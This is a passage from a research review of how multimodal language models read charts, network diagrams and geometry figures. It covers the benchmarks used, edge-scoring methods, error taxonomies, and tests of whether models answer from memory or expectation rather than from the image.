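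Small changes in drawing style also affected PaLI-3. Its accuracy on scatter plots fell from 29.5% to 21.3% when the researchers added gridlines, which are meant to make values easier to read, and rose to 43.7% when they drew the same data with a different charting library. Gemini and GPT-4V scored 77.7% and 79.4% on scatter plots whose titles contained the correct answer, about twice as high as with no title. Titles with a wrong answer lowered their scores by about 5 and 8 points. The researchers told the models to use only the figure, but a title is part of the figure, so following it is not clearly a mistake.

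### Position and length compared with area and colour

In the 1980s the statisticians William Cleveland and Robert McGill ranked visual encodings by how precisely people judge them. Position along a common scale came first, followed by length, with area lower and shades of colour near the bottom. Designers still use this ranking, and two of the tests show how well it applies to models.

Mukherjee and Ren at Apple built a benchmark of 2,250 questions about 2,076 simple charts. It combines six encodings (position, length, area, colour lightness, hue and shape) with up to eight tasks. In the value-reading task, the model typically has to give the value of one bar or circle, and an answer within 5% counts as correct.

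| Encoding | GPT-4o | OpenAI o1 | Phi-3.5-Vision | InternVL2-26B | Molmo-7B-D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 54% | 48% | 72% | 48% | 60% |
| Length | 38% | 34% | 64% | 72% | 64% |
| Area | 20% | 14% | 12% | 10% | 8% |
| Colour lightness | 16% | 16% | 4% | 0% | 4% |

All five models read position and length better than area and colour. However, the values came from a bell curve centred on 50 with a standard deviation of 5, so a model that always answered "50" would land within 5% of the truth about 38% of the time. GPT-4o's 38% on length is therefore weak evidence that it read the bars. On area and colour, every model did worse than always answering "50". Each score rests on only 25 or 50 questions, too few for differences of a few points to be meaningful.

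GPT-4o could compare areas and colours but failed when it had to convert them into numbers. It picked out the largest or smallest shape 96% of the time and the darkest or lightest circle every time, and it always correctly chose which of two charts had larger or darker marks on average. Converting a size or shade into a number required a legend, whereas the charts for position and length had an axis. This design therefore cannot separate a weakness with area and colour from a weakness with legends.

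Larger models were not reliably better. The 26-billion-parameter version of InternVL2 did little or no better than the 2-billion-parameter version on many combinations of task and visual encoding. Asking GPT-4o to reason step by step helped mainly with tasks that involve counting and then comparing or calculating.

The other test, by Zhang, Yang and colleagues, included charts that showed values through a single encoding, with written instructions for reading the unusual ones. Across all ten kinds of question, GPT-4o scored 41.2% with position alone, 22.6% with area, 21.1% with colour and 17.6% with length. People scored 94.8% with position and between 81% and 83% with the other three. Both did best with position, but GPT-4o did worst with length, which should rank second.

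An ordinary bar shows its value through the position of its top, its length and its area, and GPT-4o scored 53.4% on ordinary unlabelled bar charts. With position and length but not area, its score fell to 22.9%. When the bars had all three and also varied in colour with the value, it scored 27.7%. People scored between 94% and 97% on all of these. If the models had learned to read each encoding separately, adding colour should have helped or made no difference. Their scores depended more on whether the chart looked like a common type than on how many encodings it used.

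Models thus match the human ranking at the top, where they do best with position, and roughly at the bottom, where they fail on anything that needs a legend, but it predicts little in between. The ranking also applies only to reading values. In the Apple test, GPT-4o found the extreme mark at least 93% of the time with every encoding.

### Stacked bars, pie charts and colour

Charts made of coloured segments combine several of these difficulties. Li, Miao and colleagues (2024), in *Visualization Literacy of Multimodal Large Language Models*, examined GPT-4o's errors on them by adding aids to a chart until the model answered correctly in all ten runs. One question asked for the price of peanuts in Seoul on a stacked bar chart. GPT-4o chose the correct option, 6.1, in three runs and 7.5 in five. In its explanation, the segment ran from 35 to 42.5, although the top of the bar was visibly less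 than halfway from 40 to 45. If the 35 was right, the top was at 41.1, so misreading it by about 3% made the price 23% too high.

Giving the segment a more distinct colour made GPT-4o less accurate, with one correct answer in ten. Writing the right axis values on the chart raised that to five. GPT-4o was correct every time only when the researchers printed the price itself. It also misread a pie chart on which Samsung held 17.6% of the smartphone market. It chose 25.3% in six of ten runs, and dashed lines dividing the pie into quarters did not help.

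Valentim and Dhanoa (2025), in *The Plot Thickens*, varied the parts of a chart more systematically. They redrew the charts from the VLAT, the multiple-choice test that Bendeck and Stasko had used, in 380 versions with different chart types, ten colour palettes and two title styles. They put each question 20 times to GPT-4o and to a Gemini model, which the paper calls Gemini 2.0 Pro in one place and Gemini 1.5 Flash in others.

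Chart type mattered most. The models averaged 6.1 correct answers out of 20 on stacked bar charts and did considerably better on bar charts, line charts and scatter plots. When the researchers redrew the data of a stacked bar chart as a line chart, accuracy rose by 0.65 standard deviations, and the models declined to answer about 8 fewer times in 20. A line chart puts every series on the same baseline, so the reader no longer has to subtract to find a value. A title that hinted at a finding lowered accuracy by only 0.06 standard deviations. The colour palette had no detectable effect, and the averages for all ten palettes fell between 10.0 and 10.9 correct answers.

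Pie charts had the best results in this study, with 89% of questions answered correctly in all 20 attempts. They were among the worst in *Do MLLMs See What We See?*, the January 2026 analysis of chart-reading errors, where Claude Sonnet 4 scored 46.7% on them and Qwen3-VL, the strongest model overall, scored 66.7%. Qwen3-VL scored lowest on stacked bar charts, at 52%, but made no errors on several other types, including histograms and area charts.

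The two studies most likely disagree about pie charts because they used different data. Valentim and Dhanoa kept VLAT's original data, and its pie chart shows real smartphone market shares, which models may have learned from text. The 2026 study used reVLAT, which asks the same questions about artificial data. It also asked only three pie chart questions, five times each, so its score of 46.7% means 7 correct answers out of 15. Neither study gives a firm ranking for pie charts, but models had difficulty with stacked bars in both.

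The 2026 study attributes the trouble with segmented charts to having to use colour to identify a category while judging a height, angle or area. That is compatible with the other study's finding that the choice of palette makes no difference, if the hard part is matching segments to a legend at all. Particular colours can still mislead models. On a chart of Olympic medals, GPT-4o apparently took a brownish segment for gold because the gold segment was orange, and it found the country with the lowest share of gold in only one run out of ten. Li and colleagues raised this to ten out of ten by recolouring the segment dark blue and adding a dashed line for comparison, but neither change alone was enough. Recolouring did not help in the peanut example, which suggests that the missing baseline is at least as large a problem as the colour.

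### A classification of 309 wrong answers

Accuracy scores show which charts are hard but not what kind of mistake a model makes. For *Do MLLMs See What We See?*, researchers at the University of Toronto sorted four models' wrong answers by hand. Each model answered the 53 reVLAT questions with the options in five different orders, for 265 answers in total. It could choose "I'm not sure", and had to give a short explanation and up to five image coordinates for the places it had used. Qwen3-VL was right 86.4% of the time (36 errors), Claude Sonnet 4 74.7% (67), Gemini 2.5 73.2% (71) and GPT-5 49.1% (135), which gave the researchers 309 errors to sort.

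The researchers started from an earlier classification of the mistakes of 120 people on the VLAT and extended it where the models' explanations did not fit. The result has four groups, which the study calls barriers:

| Barrier | Types of mistake |
|---|---|
| Translation | Misunderstanding the task; misinterpreting a vague word such as "large" |
| Visual perception | Misreading a colour; misreading a value; using the wrong mark |
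| Visual reasoning | Wrong comparison; faulty logic; a conclusion that contradicts the values just read; a conclusion that ignores relevant information |
| Coherence | An explanation that contradicts itself or the answer; an answer that changes with the order of the options |

The first two groups match mistakes that people make. The researchers found the last two, visual reasoning and coherence, only in the models. In one example, Claude was asked how many countries in a bar chart of internet speeds in Asia were slower than South Korea. It read South Korea's speed as about 14.5 and listed ten countries as slower, including China and Vietnam, both of which it had read as 16.8. Removing those two leaves eight, the correct answer, but Claude answered eleven. It read the chart well enough to answer this question but made mistakes in comparing and counting.

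The study breaks down the types of mistake by chart only for Claude. On the hardest charts, pie charts and stacked bars, Claude's main mistake was misreading values. On line and area charts, its errors were spread more evenly over reasoning and coherence. Perception errors were therefore most common where values are hardest to measure, and other errors were more noticeable where measuring is easy.

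The label "machine-specific" is less well supported than the classification. In the earlier study, people answered in their own words, so the order of the options could not have influenced them. The 2026 study acknowledges that people also draw conclusions that contradict what they have just read.

The explanations are also an imperfect guide to what caused an error, because the required response format put the chosen option before the explanation. A model that had not worked out the answer beforehand would choose a letter and only then analyze the chart. If its analysis led to a different answer, it could no longer change its choice, and the researchers would record a coherence error that the format had helped to produce.

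## Following connections in network diagrams and flowcharts

To read a bar without a data label, a reader compares the end of the bar with the axis. The information in a network diagram lies in its edges, and a reader has to follow each one from end to end. Models have found nodes much more easily than edges since the earliest tests.

### Early tests of GPT-4 on networks

In *AVA*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-4V on several kinds of picture before choosing which to use in a visualization tool. On drawings of networks, GPT-4V found a named node every time but counted the nodes correctly only 50% of the time. It judged whether two nodes were connected, directly or through other nodes, with 70% accuracy, where guessing would score 50%. It identified a node's neighbours, the nodes one edge away, in only 10% of cases. All the scores are multiples of 10%, which suggests about ten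 trials per task, and the researchers did not consider the test rigorous. They still relied on the results when they limited their tool to scatter plots and 3D images.

In a larger test from May 2024, *Multimodal LLMs Struggle with Basic Visual Network Analysis* (Williams and Carley, 2024) gave GPT-4 and LLaVA-1.5, a small open model, five tasks that a person who knows the terms can solve by counting. Two were about degree, the number of edges that meet at a node. For 20 random networks of up to 20 nodes, the models had to give the highest degree and name the nodes that had it. GPT-4 gave the correct highest degree for 35–53% of the networks, depending on the wording of the question and on whether the nodes were marked with letters or numbers. LLaVA was correct for 0–15%. One network had a single edge, so its highest degree was one, but in three of four runs GPT-4 answered two.

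Two other tasks used 100 drawings, each showing a network in several separate pieces. GPT-4 counted the pieces correctly in 39% of the drawings and counted the isolated nodes, which have no edges, correctly in 67%. A reader can spot an isolated node without following any edges, but counting the pieces requires knowing which nodes the edges join.

The last task showed three people joined by three edges, blue for "like" and red for "dislike". Social scientists call such a triangle balanced if the number of likes is odd. GPT-4 classified 51% of 80 triangles correctly, no better than guessing. It was right on 75% of the triangles with three edges of the same colour but on only 43% of those with mixed colours. Adding a definition of balance to the question raised the score for single-colour triangles to 95% and lowered the score for mixed ones to 33%. Not all the errors came from misreading the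 diagram, since GPT-4 once correctly described all three edges as dislikes and then called the triangle balanced.

### Why an edge is harder to read than a node

A node is usually a box or dot with a label inside or beside it, so the model can read it in one place. An edge may cross the whole picture, and its meaning depends on what is at both ends. There are also many more possible edges than nodes. A diagram with 20 nodes has 20 × 19 = 380 ordered pairs that an arrow could join, and a model that lists the connections must in effect decide whether each pair is connected.

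The direction of an edge may depend on very few pixels. A triangular arrowhead 10 pixels long and 10 wide covers 50 pixels, about 6% of the 28-by-28-pixel area that one vector often represents. If the system shrinks the image to half its width before the model receives it, the arrowhead covers about 12 pixels.

Where two edges cross, a reader has to work out which way each one continues. *TraversalBench* (Petrova, Chen and Soljačić, 2026) tests this with 6,192 basic images, each showing one bent line with a coloured marker at every corner. The line can cross itself up to 12 times, and the model has to list the markers in order from the start. Gemini 3.1 Pro listed the full sequence correctly for 82.3% of the images and GPT-5.4 for 78.2%, but Claude Opus 4.6 for only 12.8%. Claude still named 46.5% of the individual markers correctly, so it often followed part of the line before going wrong.

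Accuracy was fairly stable up to the first crossing, where it dropped sharply. More turns and markers also lowered accuracy, but less abruptly. Accuracy fell gradually as the model passed more of the other lines drawn near the path. In a separate test, the models did better on paths that ran from left to right than from right to left, which could matter for flowcharts that go against the usual reading order.

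Models also make mistakes when no lines cross. In *VLMs Trace Without Tracking*, Hong, Kim and colleagues (2026) had six models follow non-crossing wires on a circuit board and name the coloured dots along each one. Gemini 3 Flash did best, at 76.7%, followed by GPT-5.4 at 51.8%. In 40–54% of the failures, the model started on the right wire and then switched to one beside it.

The same researchers then drew a single spiral with eight dots on it and wound it more tightly without changing its length. People's accuracy barely changed, from 100% to 98.6%. GPT-5.4 fell from 94.7% to 20.3% and Gemini 3 Flash from 96.0% to 48.3%, often because the model jumped outward to the next turn of the spiral. Doubling the image resolution did not help much. Models had made similar errors on BlindTest's subway maps in 2024, but those paths also turned and crossed one another, whereas the spiral isolates the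 effect of a nearby line.

### Scoring a whole diagram with edge F1

A model can get half the points on yes-or-no questions about single connections by guessing. Asking it to list every connection in the diagram is a stricter test, usually scored by edge F1, which combines precision and recall. If a diagram has 6 edges and a model lists 5, 3 of them correct, its precision is 3/5, its recall is 3/6 and its edge F1 is about 0.55.

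An edge counts as correct only if the model gives both ends and the direction correctly. Reversing an arrow lowers the score more than omitting it, because a reversal adds a false edge as well as leaving out a true one. A model that lists all 6 edges but reverses 2 scores 0.67, while one that omits those 2 scores 0.8. In the two studies below, the answer key lists a line without an arrowhead in both directions, so a model that lists every such line only once cannot score above 0.67, even if it has read the drawing perfectly.

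*TopoAgent* (Guo, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used this measure on 180 real diagrams from textbooks, websites and papers. There are 54 "web-style" diagrams, such as food webs with arrows from prey to predator, and 126 "network-style" diagrams, such as plans of computer networks, where most lines run both ways. GPT-4o scored 93.3 out of 100 for nodes on the web-style diagrams but only 32.8 for edges. Of the edges it listed, 38% were right, and it found 30% of the edges in the diagrams. On the network-style diagrams it scored 85.2 for nodes and 53.5 for edges.

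An unfair choice of diagrams is unlikely to explain these low scores. GPT-4o itself filtered out unclear diagrams and drafted the answer key, which people then corrected. Any bias this introduced probably helped GPT-4o.

The TopoAgent system splits the task into steps. It cuts the diagram into regions, reads the text in them and lists the nodes. It then asks for the edges that leave each node, one node at a time, and finally removes edges that contradict each other. This raised edge F1 to 45.8 on the web-style diagrams and 58.1 on the network-style ones. Without the node-by-node questions, recall on web-style diagrams fell from 49.9% to 37.2%. The last step also forces the result to be a single connected network, which would delete correct edges from a diagram that has separate parts.

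### How much newer models have improved

GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models do much better. *Knossos and Ariadne* (Guo, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), from largely the same group, tested it alongside GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 in October 2026. The benchmark, Knossos, has 19,200 diagrams in six domains, all drawn by a program, so the answer key matches each drawing exactly. The test uses 1,200 of them, 200 per domain. The researchers used the other 18,000 to train Ariadne, an 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL. The table shows edge F1 scores out of 100.

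| Domain | GPT-4o | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 | Ariadne |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food webs | 16.8 | 54.7 | 61.9 | 87.2 |
| Computer networks | 43.3 | 51.1 | 91.0 | 93.5 |
| Workflows | 46.8 | 85.6 | 80.5 | 95.5 |
| Natural processes | 43.1 | 96.5 | 89.6 | 97.8 |
| Circuits | 30.5 | 56.9 | 77.0 | 86.4 |
| Map routes | 67.0 | 77.5 | 86.6 | 89.3 |
| Average | 41.2 | 70.4 | 81.1 | 91.6 |

Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 find the nodes in these drawings almost perfectly, scoring 97.4 and 96.8. How well they find the edges still depends heavily on the kind of diagram. Both had their lowest or nearly lowest edge scores on food webs, even though a model could guess many of those edges from knowing which animals eat which.

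Claude's low scores on computer networks and circuits may partly reflect the rule that a line without arrowheads counts as a connection in both directions. If Claude often listed only one direction, it would lose recall even when it had read the diagram correctly. It is not possible to tell from the scores alone whether this happened, and GPT-5.6 did not have the same trouble with computer networks.

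The improvement also appears on real diagrams. On the 162 of TopoAgent's 180 diagrams that the new study reused, GPT-4o scored 32.8 for edges on web-style diagrams, against 80.3 for GPT-5.6 and 81.2 for Claude Opus 5. On network-style diagrams, GPT-5.6 improved much less on GPT-4o, scoring 68.7 against 54.1, and Claude scored slightly lower than GPT-4o, at 51.8.

GPT-5.6's remaining errors depend more on crowding than on arrowheads. Its edge F1 fell from 94.4 on simple diagrams to 84.9 on medium ones and 76.8 on difficult ones, which have more nodes, edges and crossings. On map routes, it scored almost the same whether the lines had arrows at one end, at both ends or a mixture of the two. It also identified connection types well. In the three domains with a legend for these types, its average edge F1 was 84.4, and 84.0 when the type also had to be correct.

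### Nodes first, then edges

Ariadne first lists all the nodes. It then takes about three nodes at a time, lists the edges that leave them, and merges the lists. Compared with answering in one go, this raised the score of an untrained Qwen3-VL-8B from 46.1 to 49.3 and that of the trained version from 80.0 to 91.6, but lowered GPT-5.6's score from 81.1 to 77.1.

Most of Ariadne's gain over the original model therefore comes from training. Training added 34 points before the researchers split the task, and splitting it added another 12. The shorter answers probably help a small model because it has less output to keep consistent. A model that can already handle the full list gains nothing from splitting, and it may do worse when a mistake in the list of nodes carries over into the edges.

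The training transferred only partly to real diagrams. Ariadne's edge F1 on the TopoAgent images was 68.6 for web-style and 53.2 for network-style, below GPT-5.6 on both. These scores were low partly because Ariadne had become worse than the original model at listing the nodes in unfamiliar drawings. With the original model's nodes, its average edge score rose from 60.9 to 67.3. Given a perfect list of nodes, it reached 78.2, so it still made mistakes on the edges even with the correct nodes.

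### Lines and shapes in geometry

Reading a geometry figure also depends on seeing how its lines relate, such as whether two are parallel or whether a line touches a circle. *Math Blind*, a paper by Sun, Zhang and colleagues for the ICLR 2026 conference, tests whether models can see these relations. It uses questions that people can answer at a glance, to separate perception from mathematical reasoning. An earlier version, *MATHGLANCE* (2025), describes 1,609 questions about 1,198 images, two thirds of them plane geometry and the rest solid shapes and simple charts.

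On plane geometry, GPT-4o named shapes correctly 58.4% of the time, counted them correctly 53.2% of the time, and identified relationships such as "parallel" correctly 62.5% of the time. When it had to give the coordinates of a box around a shape, it was right 1.1% of the time. That score probably exaggerates the problem, because a box counts only if it closely overlaps the true one, and a model can locate a triangle roughly without being able to give its corners as pixel coordinates. People would also struggle to give the coordinates, but they would have no trouble counting the triangles.

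Some questions also included a false statement, for example that two parallel lines were perpendicular. GPT-4o's accuracy on relationships then fell from 62.5% to 38.0%, and that of InternVL2.5-8B, a small open model, fell from 60.0% to 18.0%. Sun and colleagues call this "blind faith in text". Irrelevant text made little difference to GPT-4o. The drop does not by itself prove that the models failed to see the lines, because a pupil is also supposed to believe an exam question that says two lines are perpendicular, even if the sketch looks different.

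Training results are stronger evidence that perception was the weak point. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 200,000 examples that describe figures as lists of shapes, positions and relationships, much like the nodes and edges of a network. On plane geometry, its accuracy rose from 51.0% to 97.5% on relationships and from 3.6% to 82.9% on boxes. It gained only about 5 points each on solid shapes and charts. On public tests of mathematical problem-solving, it gained 3–4 points, so reading the figure correctly removed only a small part of its errors there.

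### When text can replace a diagram

Programs draw many diagrams from a text list of nodes and edges. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (*When Can Text Replace Vision?*, September 2026) tested whether a model answers questions better from the list than from the picture. They used 240 flowcharts and 720 questions, such as which boxes directly follow a given box or how many steps the shortest route between two boxes takes. Qwen3.5-122B, with its reasoning mode turned off, answered from one of three inputs: the image, a text version it had extracted from the image without knowing the question, or the source text used to draw the flowchart.

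The model answered 87.1% of the questions correctly from the source text, about 28% from the image, and 22.8% from the text it had extracted from the image. Extraction did not help, because the extracted text contained the model's errors in reading the image.

Part of the gap comes from 124 questions whose expected answer was "connectedTo", a label that appears in the source file but not in the picture. The model got 123 of these right with the source text and none with the other inputs. The gap remains large without these questions, with accuracy of about 85% for the source text, 33% for the image and 28% for the extracted text. The gap between source text and extracted text also grew with the size of the flowchart, from 39 points for charts with up to 10 boxes to 85 points for charts with 21 to 40.

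Accuracy depended mainly on whether the text contained the few edges that the question needed, rather than on whether the output was well formatted. Repeated attempts raised the number of usable extractions from 196 to 238 out of 240, but accuracy rose by less than one point. In a further test, a single edge in the source text was changed. The model still answered over 92% of the questions correctly when the change did not affect the answer, but gave the original answer at most 3.5% of the time when it did. The second result is almost guaranteed, since the model was correctly following a text that had become wrong, but it means that an extraction with one error in 30 edges can be useless for some questions and still work for others.

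The flowcharts in this test may also be unusually hard for the model. On program flowcharts and logic circuits that the researchers generated, it scored close to 100% from both the image and its own extracted text, once they let it retry failed extractions. On another public set of 200 flowcharts, it scored 69.8% from the image, 67.7% from the source text and 71.0% from extracted text. The source text is therefore clearly better only when the model cannot read the drawing reliably.

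The best input may also depend on the question. *See or Say Graphs* (Han, Cao and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for large networks that uses text for simple properties, such as the number of nodes or the degree of one node. For shortest paths and other questions about local structure, it draws a small, sharp picture of the relevant part. A picture of the entire network would blur the edges, and a list of every edge could be too long for the model.

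### What recent models do well, and where they fail

Models can judge a drawing's overall layout about as well as people. Miller, Wallinger and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring MLLMs Perception of Network Visualization Principles*, gave GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 pairs of drawings of the same network and asked which had lower "stress". Stress measures how far the distances between nodes on the page differ from the number of edges between them. In the original experiment, human experts were right 78% of the time, trained novices 75% and untrained novices 68%, while guessing would score 33%. Given the same instructions as the trained novices, the models did about as well as the experts.

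However, this task does not require following any particular edge. People in the original experiment mostly chose the drawing that looked more even and less tangled, and the models' explanations mentioned the same features. In one case Gemini chose the right drawing, but its explanation was that this drawing had fewer edges, although both drawings showed the same network.

Research papers contain harder diagrams, with dense text and arrows running between many small parts. For *SciFigBench*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 4,352 figures that explain the method of an AI paper and generated 40,670 questions about them. They tested the commercial models on a sample of 2,000.

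| Task | Guessing | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the text in marked boxes, in order | – | 76.8 | 71.2 |
| Does an arrow lead from box A to box B? | 50 | 55.8 | 67.3 |
| How many arrows enter or leave a box? | – | 34.7 | 55.8 |
| Can you get from A to B along the arrows? | 50 | 51.8 | 54.1 |
| Name all direct neighbours of a box | – | 38.6 | 46.1 |

GPT-5.5 was much better at reading the text in diagrams than at answering questions about the arrows, and on questions about longer paths it was barely better than guessing. Larger models weren't necessarily better at following longer paths. From the smallest to the largest Qwen3.5 model tested, the score for reading text rose by 51 points, but the score for longer paths rose by one.

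These scores are hard to reconcile with the 81.1 that GPT-5.6, a slightly newer model, achieved on Knossos. Generated diagrams have clear boxes with one label each, whereas method figures have free layouts where it is less obvious what counts as a box. The answer key is also less certain because a program matched each end of an arrow to the nearest box. Twenty people then checked the results, but Wu and colleagues expect that some errors remain. They report no human scores, so it is unclear how much of the gap comes from the questions.

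Two further tests suggest that the models do have difficulty reading the arrows. When Wu and colleagues added a second image that showed only the arrows and the marked boxes, Qwen3.5-27B's accuracy on single arrows rose from 59.2% to 70.1%. In a control on a smaller model, marking arrows in random places gave almost no improvement. Wu and colleagues also had a program detect the boxes and arrows and then search for a path by simple rules, with no language model answering the question. It was right on 65.2% of the path questions, compared with 50.2% for Qwen3.5-27B looking at the picture. The program's errors came mainly from arrows it missed, falsely detected or reversed. *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail* (2026) uses simple five-node diagrams to investigate whether a model's internal vectors already lack information about the arrows or the language model fails to use it.

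## Answering from expectation instead of from the picture

A correct answer about a chart or diagram doesn't prove that the model read it, because the model may have expected that answer. Expectations can come from memory of the data, knowledge of how such charts usually look, or the answer options. Relying on them raises a model's score when they match the picture and lowers it when they don't.

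Researchers use four controls to test whether a model used the picture. They can remove the image, so that any score above guessing must come from the question. They can replace names with neutral labels such as "Country 1", so that the model has little to recall. They can alter the data, so that answering from memory gives a wrong answer. They can also supply a blank chart or one that doesn't match the data, to see whether the content of the image affects the answers.

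### Removing the chart and the names

Li, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *See or Recall*, combined the first two controls. They asked GPT-4o questions with and without the chart, and with and without the names, years and products that could prompt a memory. A high score with neither chart nor names means the model can work out the answer from the options alone. A high score with names but no chart means it can answer from memory. If a model does worse with the names than without them, memory is causing errors.

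They applied this to the VLAT, the multiple-choice chart-reading test, and to a copy of it with randomly generated data. They also tested samples of 50 questions from ChartQA and from VILA, a set of multiple-choice questions that a language model wrote.

| Test | Chart and names | Chart, no names | Names, no chart | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLAT | 57.6% | 55.2% | 42.7% | 37.4% |
| VLAT with random data | 44.2% | 62.4% | 39.3% | 38.5% |
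| VILA sample | 52% | 34% | 34% | 32% |
| ChartQA sample | 92% | 86% | 14% | 0% |

Guessing would get about a third of VLAT questions right, since each has two to four options. GPT-4o scored about 10 points above that without seeing any charts, and another 15 points higher with them.

Results varied widely between questions, which the averages don't show. One VLAT question shows a treemap, a chart of nested rectangles sized by value, and asks which website had the most visitors in 2010. GPT-4o always chose the right site, with or without the chart. When the researchers replaced the companies' names with letters, it found the largest rectangle only 43% of the time. On a question about an area chart, removing the names instead raised accuracy from 3% to 93%.

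A model that seems to answer from memory may instead be using a clue in the answer options. Without the chart, GPT-4o correctly gave the range of oil prices in 2015 and attributed it to oversupply and weak demand. But it still chose the right range 90% of the time when the question no longer mentioned oil or the year, explaining that this range combined two of the other options. With the chart and the full question, it was right only 67% of the time.

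ChartQA was much less open to such shortcuts. Its questions have no options to choose from, and most of the answers are printed on the charts. Of all the human-written test questions in ChartQA, GPT-4o answered 84.5% correctly with the chart and about 16% correctly both with and without it.

The results for VILA are harder to interpret. GPT-4o did little better than guessing with only the chart or only the names, but reached 52% with both. Li, Miao and colleagues attribute this to memory and vision working together. Removing the names may also have made some questions harder to match to the chart. The researchers acknowledge that their method can't show how a model reaches its answer when it has the chart.

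### Altering the data

On the copy of the VLAT with random data, where remembered facts can be wrong, GPT-4o scored 18 points higher without the names than with them. One question asked which company had the smallest share of the smartphone market. The correct answer in the altered pie chart was Apple, but GPT-4o usually chose Lenovo and was right in only 30% of attempts. With letters in place of the company names, it was right every time. It could evidently see which slice was smallest, so the wrong answers came from what it associated with the names. Adding an instruction to focus on the information in the visualization made no detectable difference.

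Hong, Seto and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Have Visualization Literacy?*, found similar behaviour in an earlier version of GPT-4 and in Google's Gemini Pro Vision. They redrew the VLAT charts with random values, making sure every correct answer changed. They asked each model each of the 53 questions 120 times with the chart and 120 times without it, varying the order of the options, for 25,440 trials in total.

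GPT-4 beat the average person on 14 of the 53 questions, and Gemini did so on 15. Both models beat random guessing on fewer than half. The human scores came from the original charts because Hong and colleagues didn't test people on the altered ones, but the gaps are often too large for this to matter. For example, 98% of people correctly answered which Asian country had the fastest internet, while GPT-4 was right 0% of the time and Gemini 1%.

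Guessing would get some answers right, so a score of 0% means the model is consistently biased toward a particular wrong answer. GPT-4 also scored 0% on a true-or-false question about whether Lenovo's market share was larger than Samsung's.

Hong and colleagues also conclude that the models relied mostly on prior knowledge, but from a different comparison, between accuracy with and without the chart. Across 49 combinations of chart type and task, having the chart significantly improved GPT-4's accuracy in only 18 and Gemini's in only 20. This is weaker evidence, because a model that tries to read a chart and misreads it also gains nothing from having it. The trials without charts also used text-only versions of the models, so the two conditions differed in more than the image.

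In a cleaner test, they replaced the real names with neutral labels such as "City 1" and "Party A". GPT-4's accuracy on 40 questions rose from 30.9% to 42.0%, and Gemini's from 39.0% to 43.1%. GPT-4 improved most on a chart of approval ratings for American political parties, from 4% to 37%.

Memory influenced the answers even more when the questions had no answer options. One altered map showed unemployment of 1.1–2.3% in Indiana. In 480 attempts, half of them with the map, Gemini gave a figure in that range once and GPT-4 never did. Both gave figures close to the real rate.

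### Background knowledge in diagrams

*Do Vision-Language Models Really Understand Visual Language?* (Hou, Giledereli and colleagues, 2024) tests for the same shortcut in diagrams. It uses clean synthetic diagrams and 1,001 annotated real ones from six domains. Separate questions cover the entities (the things a diagram shows) and the relations between them. Some questions require only recognition, while others require several steps of reasoning.

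Hou and colleagues found that the models were good at spotting entities but often failed to work out how they were related. When the models answered questions about relations correctly, it was largely because they used background knowledge as a shortcut. The researchers concluded that the models' impressive results on diagram reasoning were an illusion. *Chimera* (Chi, Hou and colleagues, 2025), a later paper from the same group, treats knowledge as one of several shortcuts and tests for them with 7,500 diagrams.

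General knowledge helps most with questions about a single familiar relation. It helps less when a model has to list every connection, as GPT-4o's low edge score on the food webs in Knossos shows. A food web drawn by a program may leave out relations that exist in nature, and each one a model adds from this knowledge lowers its precision.

### Plots that contradict expectation

In the tests described so far, models received a finished chart and a question. Models now also write the code for a plot, look at the result and describe it to a user. Posit, a company that makes data analysis software, built a test called bluffbench to check whether models notice when such a plot differs from what they expected. *When plotting, LLMs see what they expect to see* (Couch and Altman, 2025) describes the first version.

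In 11 of the cases, the researchers secretly altered a dataset well known among programmers. One lists the horsepower and fuel efficiency of car models. Efficiency normally falls as horsepower rises, but the researchers reversed the trend by subtracting each car's horsepower from the highest value in the data. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each plotted the altered data and received an image with points rising to the right, but reported that efficiency fell as horsepower rose.

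Another 13 cases used invented data with suggestive names. In one, exam scores had almost no relation to hours of study, except that a group of students who studied 20–25 hours a week did far better than everyone else. Models often mentioned this group, but across these 13 cases they were right only 50–65% of the time.

In *LLMs interpret plots well, until expectations interfere*, Altman and Couch (2026) then tested whether the models could read such plots at all, using datasets with names like "x" and "y" that give no hint of the result. Claude Opus 4.5 described 92% of these plots correctly, Gemini 2.5 Pro 85% and GPT-5.2 100%. The same three models largely failed on the altered well-known datasets. None ever reported that larger diamonds were cheaper, even though the plot clearly showed it.

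Attempted fixes showed that the models could extract the trend from the image, and that the error arose when they combined it with their prior expectations. In one fix, a second copy of the model, which had not seen the conversation, described the plot while ignoring the axis labels. Its descriptions were fairly accurate, but the main model doubted or ignored them. With the diamonds, the second copy correctly described a negative relationship, and the main model still reported a positive one. In another fix, the model first wrote a memo about the visual pattern alone. This raised accuracy on the invented datasets to 92% but didn't help with the well-known ones.

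Newer models have mostly overcome this. *LLMs are getting much better at interpreting counterintuitive plots* (Couch and Altman, June 2026) reports that the best score on the altered well-known datasets rose from 9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 33% for GPT-5.2, 67% for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 73% for Claude Fable 5. Most of Fable's failures occurred when a biology safety filter passed the request to an older model, so 73% understates what Fable can do. However, the test had been public for months, so newer models may have learned about it in training.

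In July, Posit (2026) published a much harder version, bluffbench2. During an ordinary data analysis session, the model draws a plot with a subtle flaw, such as readings from a stuck sensor, a mix of units, or a few points that lie exactly on a line because somebody filled in missing values. The model gets full marks for mentioning the flaw unprompted and half marks for mentioning it only after the user asks what it sees. Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash tied for the top score, 16%.

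Expectation probably explains little of this result. When the researchers made the flaws slightly more obvious, the models mentioned them consistently, so Posit attributes the low scores to limited vision rather than reluctance to report problems. The plots were hard by design, and there is no human score for comparison. Models sometimes added a fitted trend line without being asked, and were then much less likely to notice the flaw.

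### When a chart improves the answer

If models usually ignored charts and relied on information they already had, adding a chart to a table of numbers would not change their answers. Li, Sun and Wattenberg (2025) tested this with GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in *Does visualization help AI understand data?* They generated 1,200 datasets containing either two to five clusters of points, points along a parabola, or points along a line with one outlier, and asked the models to describe any patterns they found.

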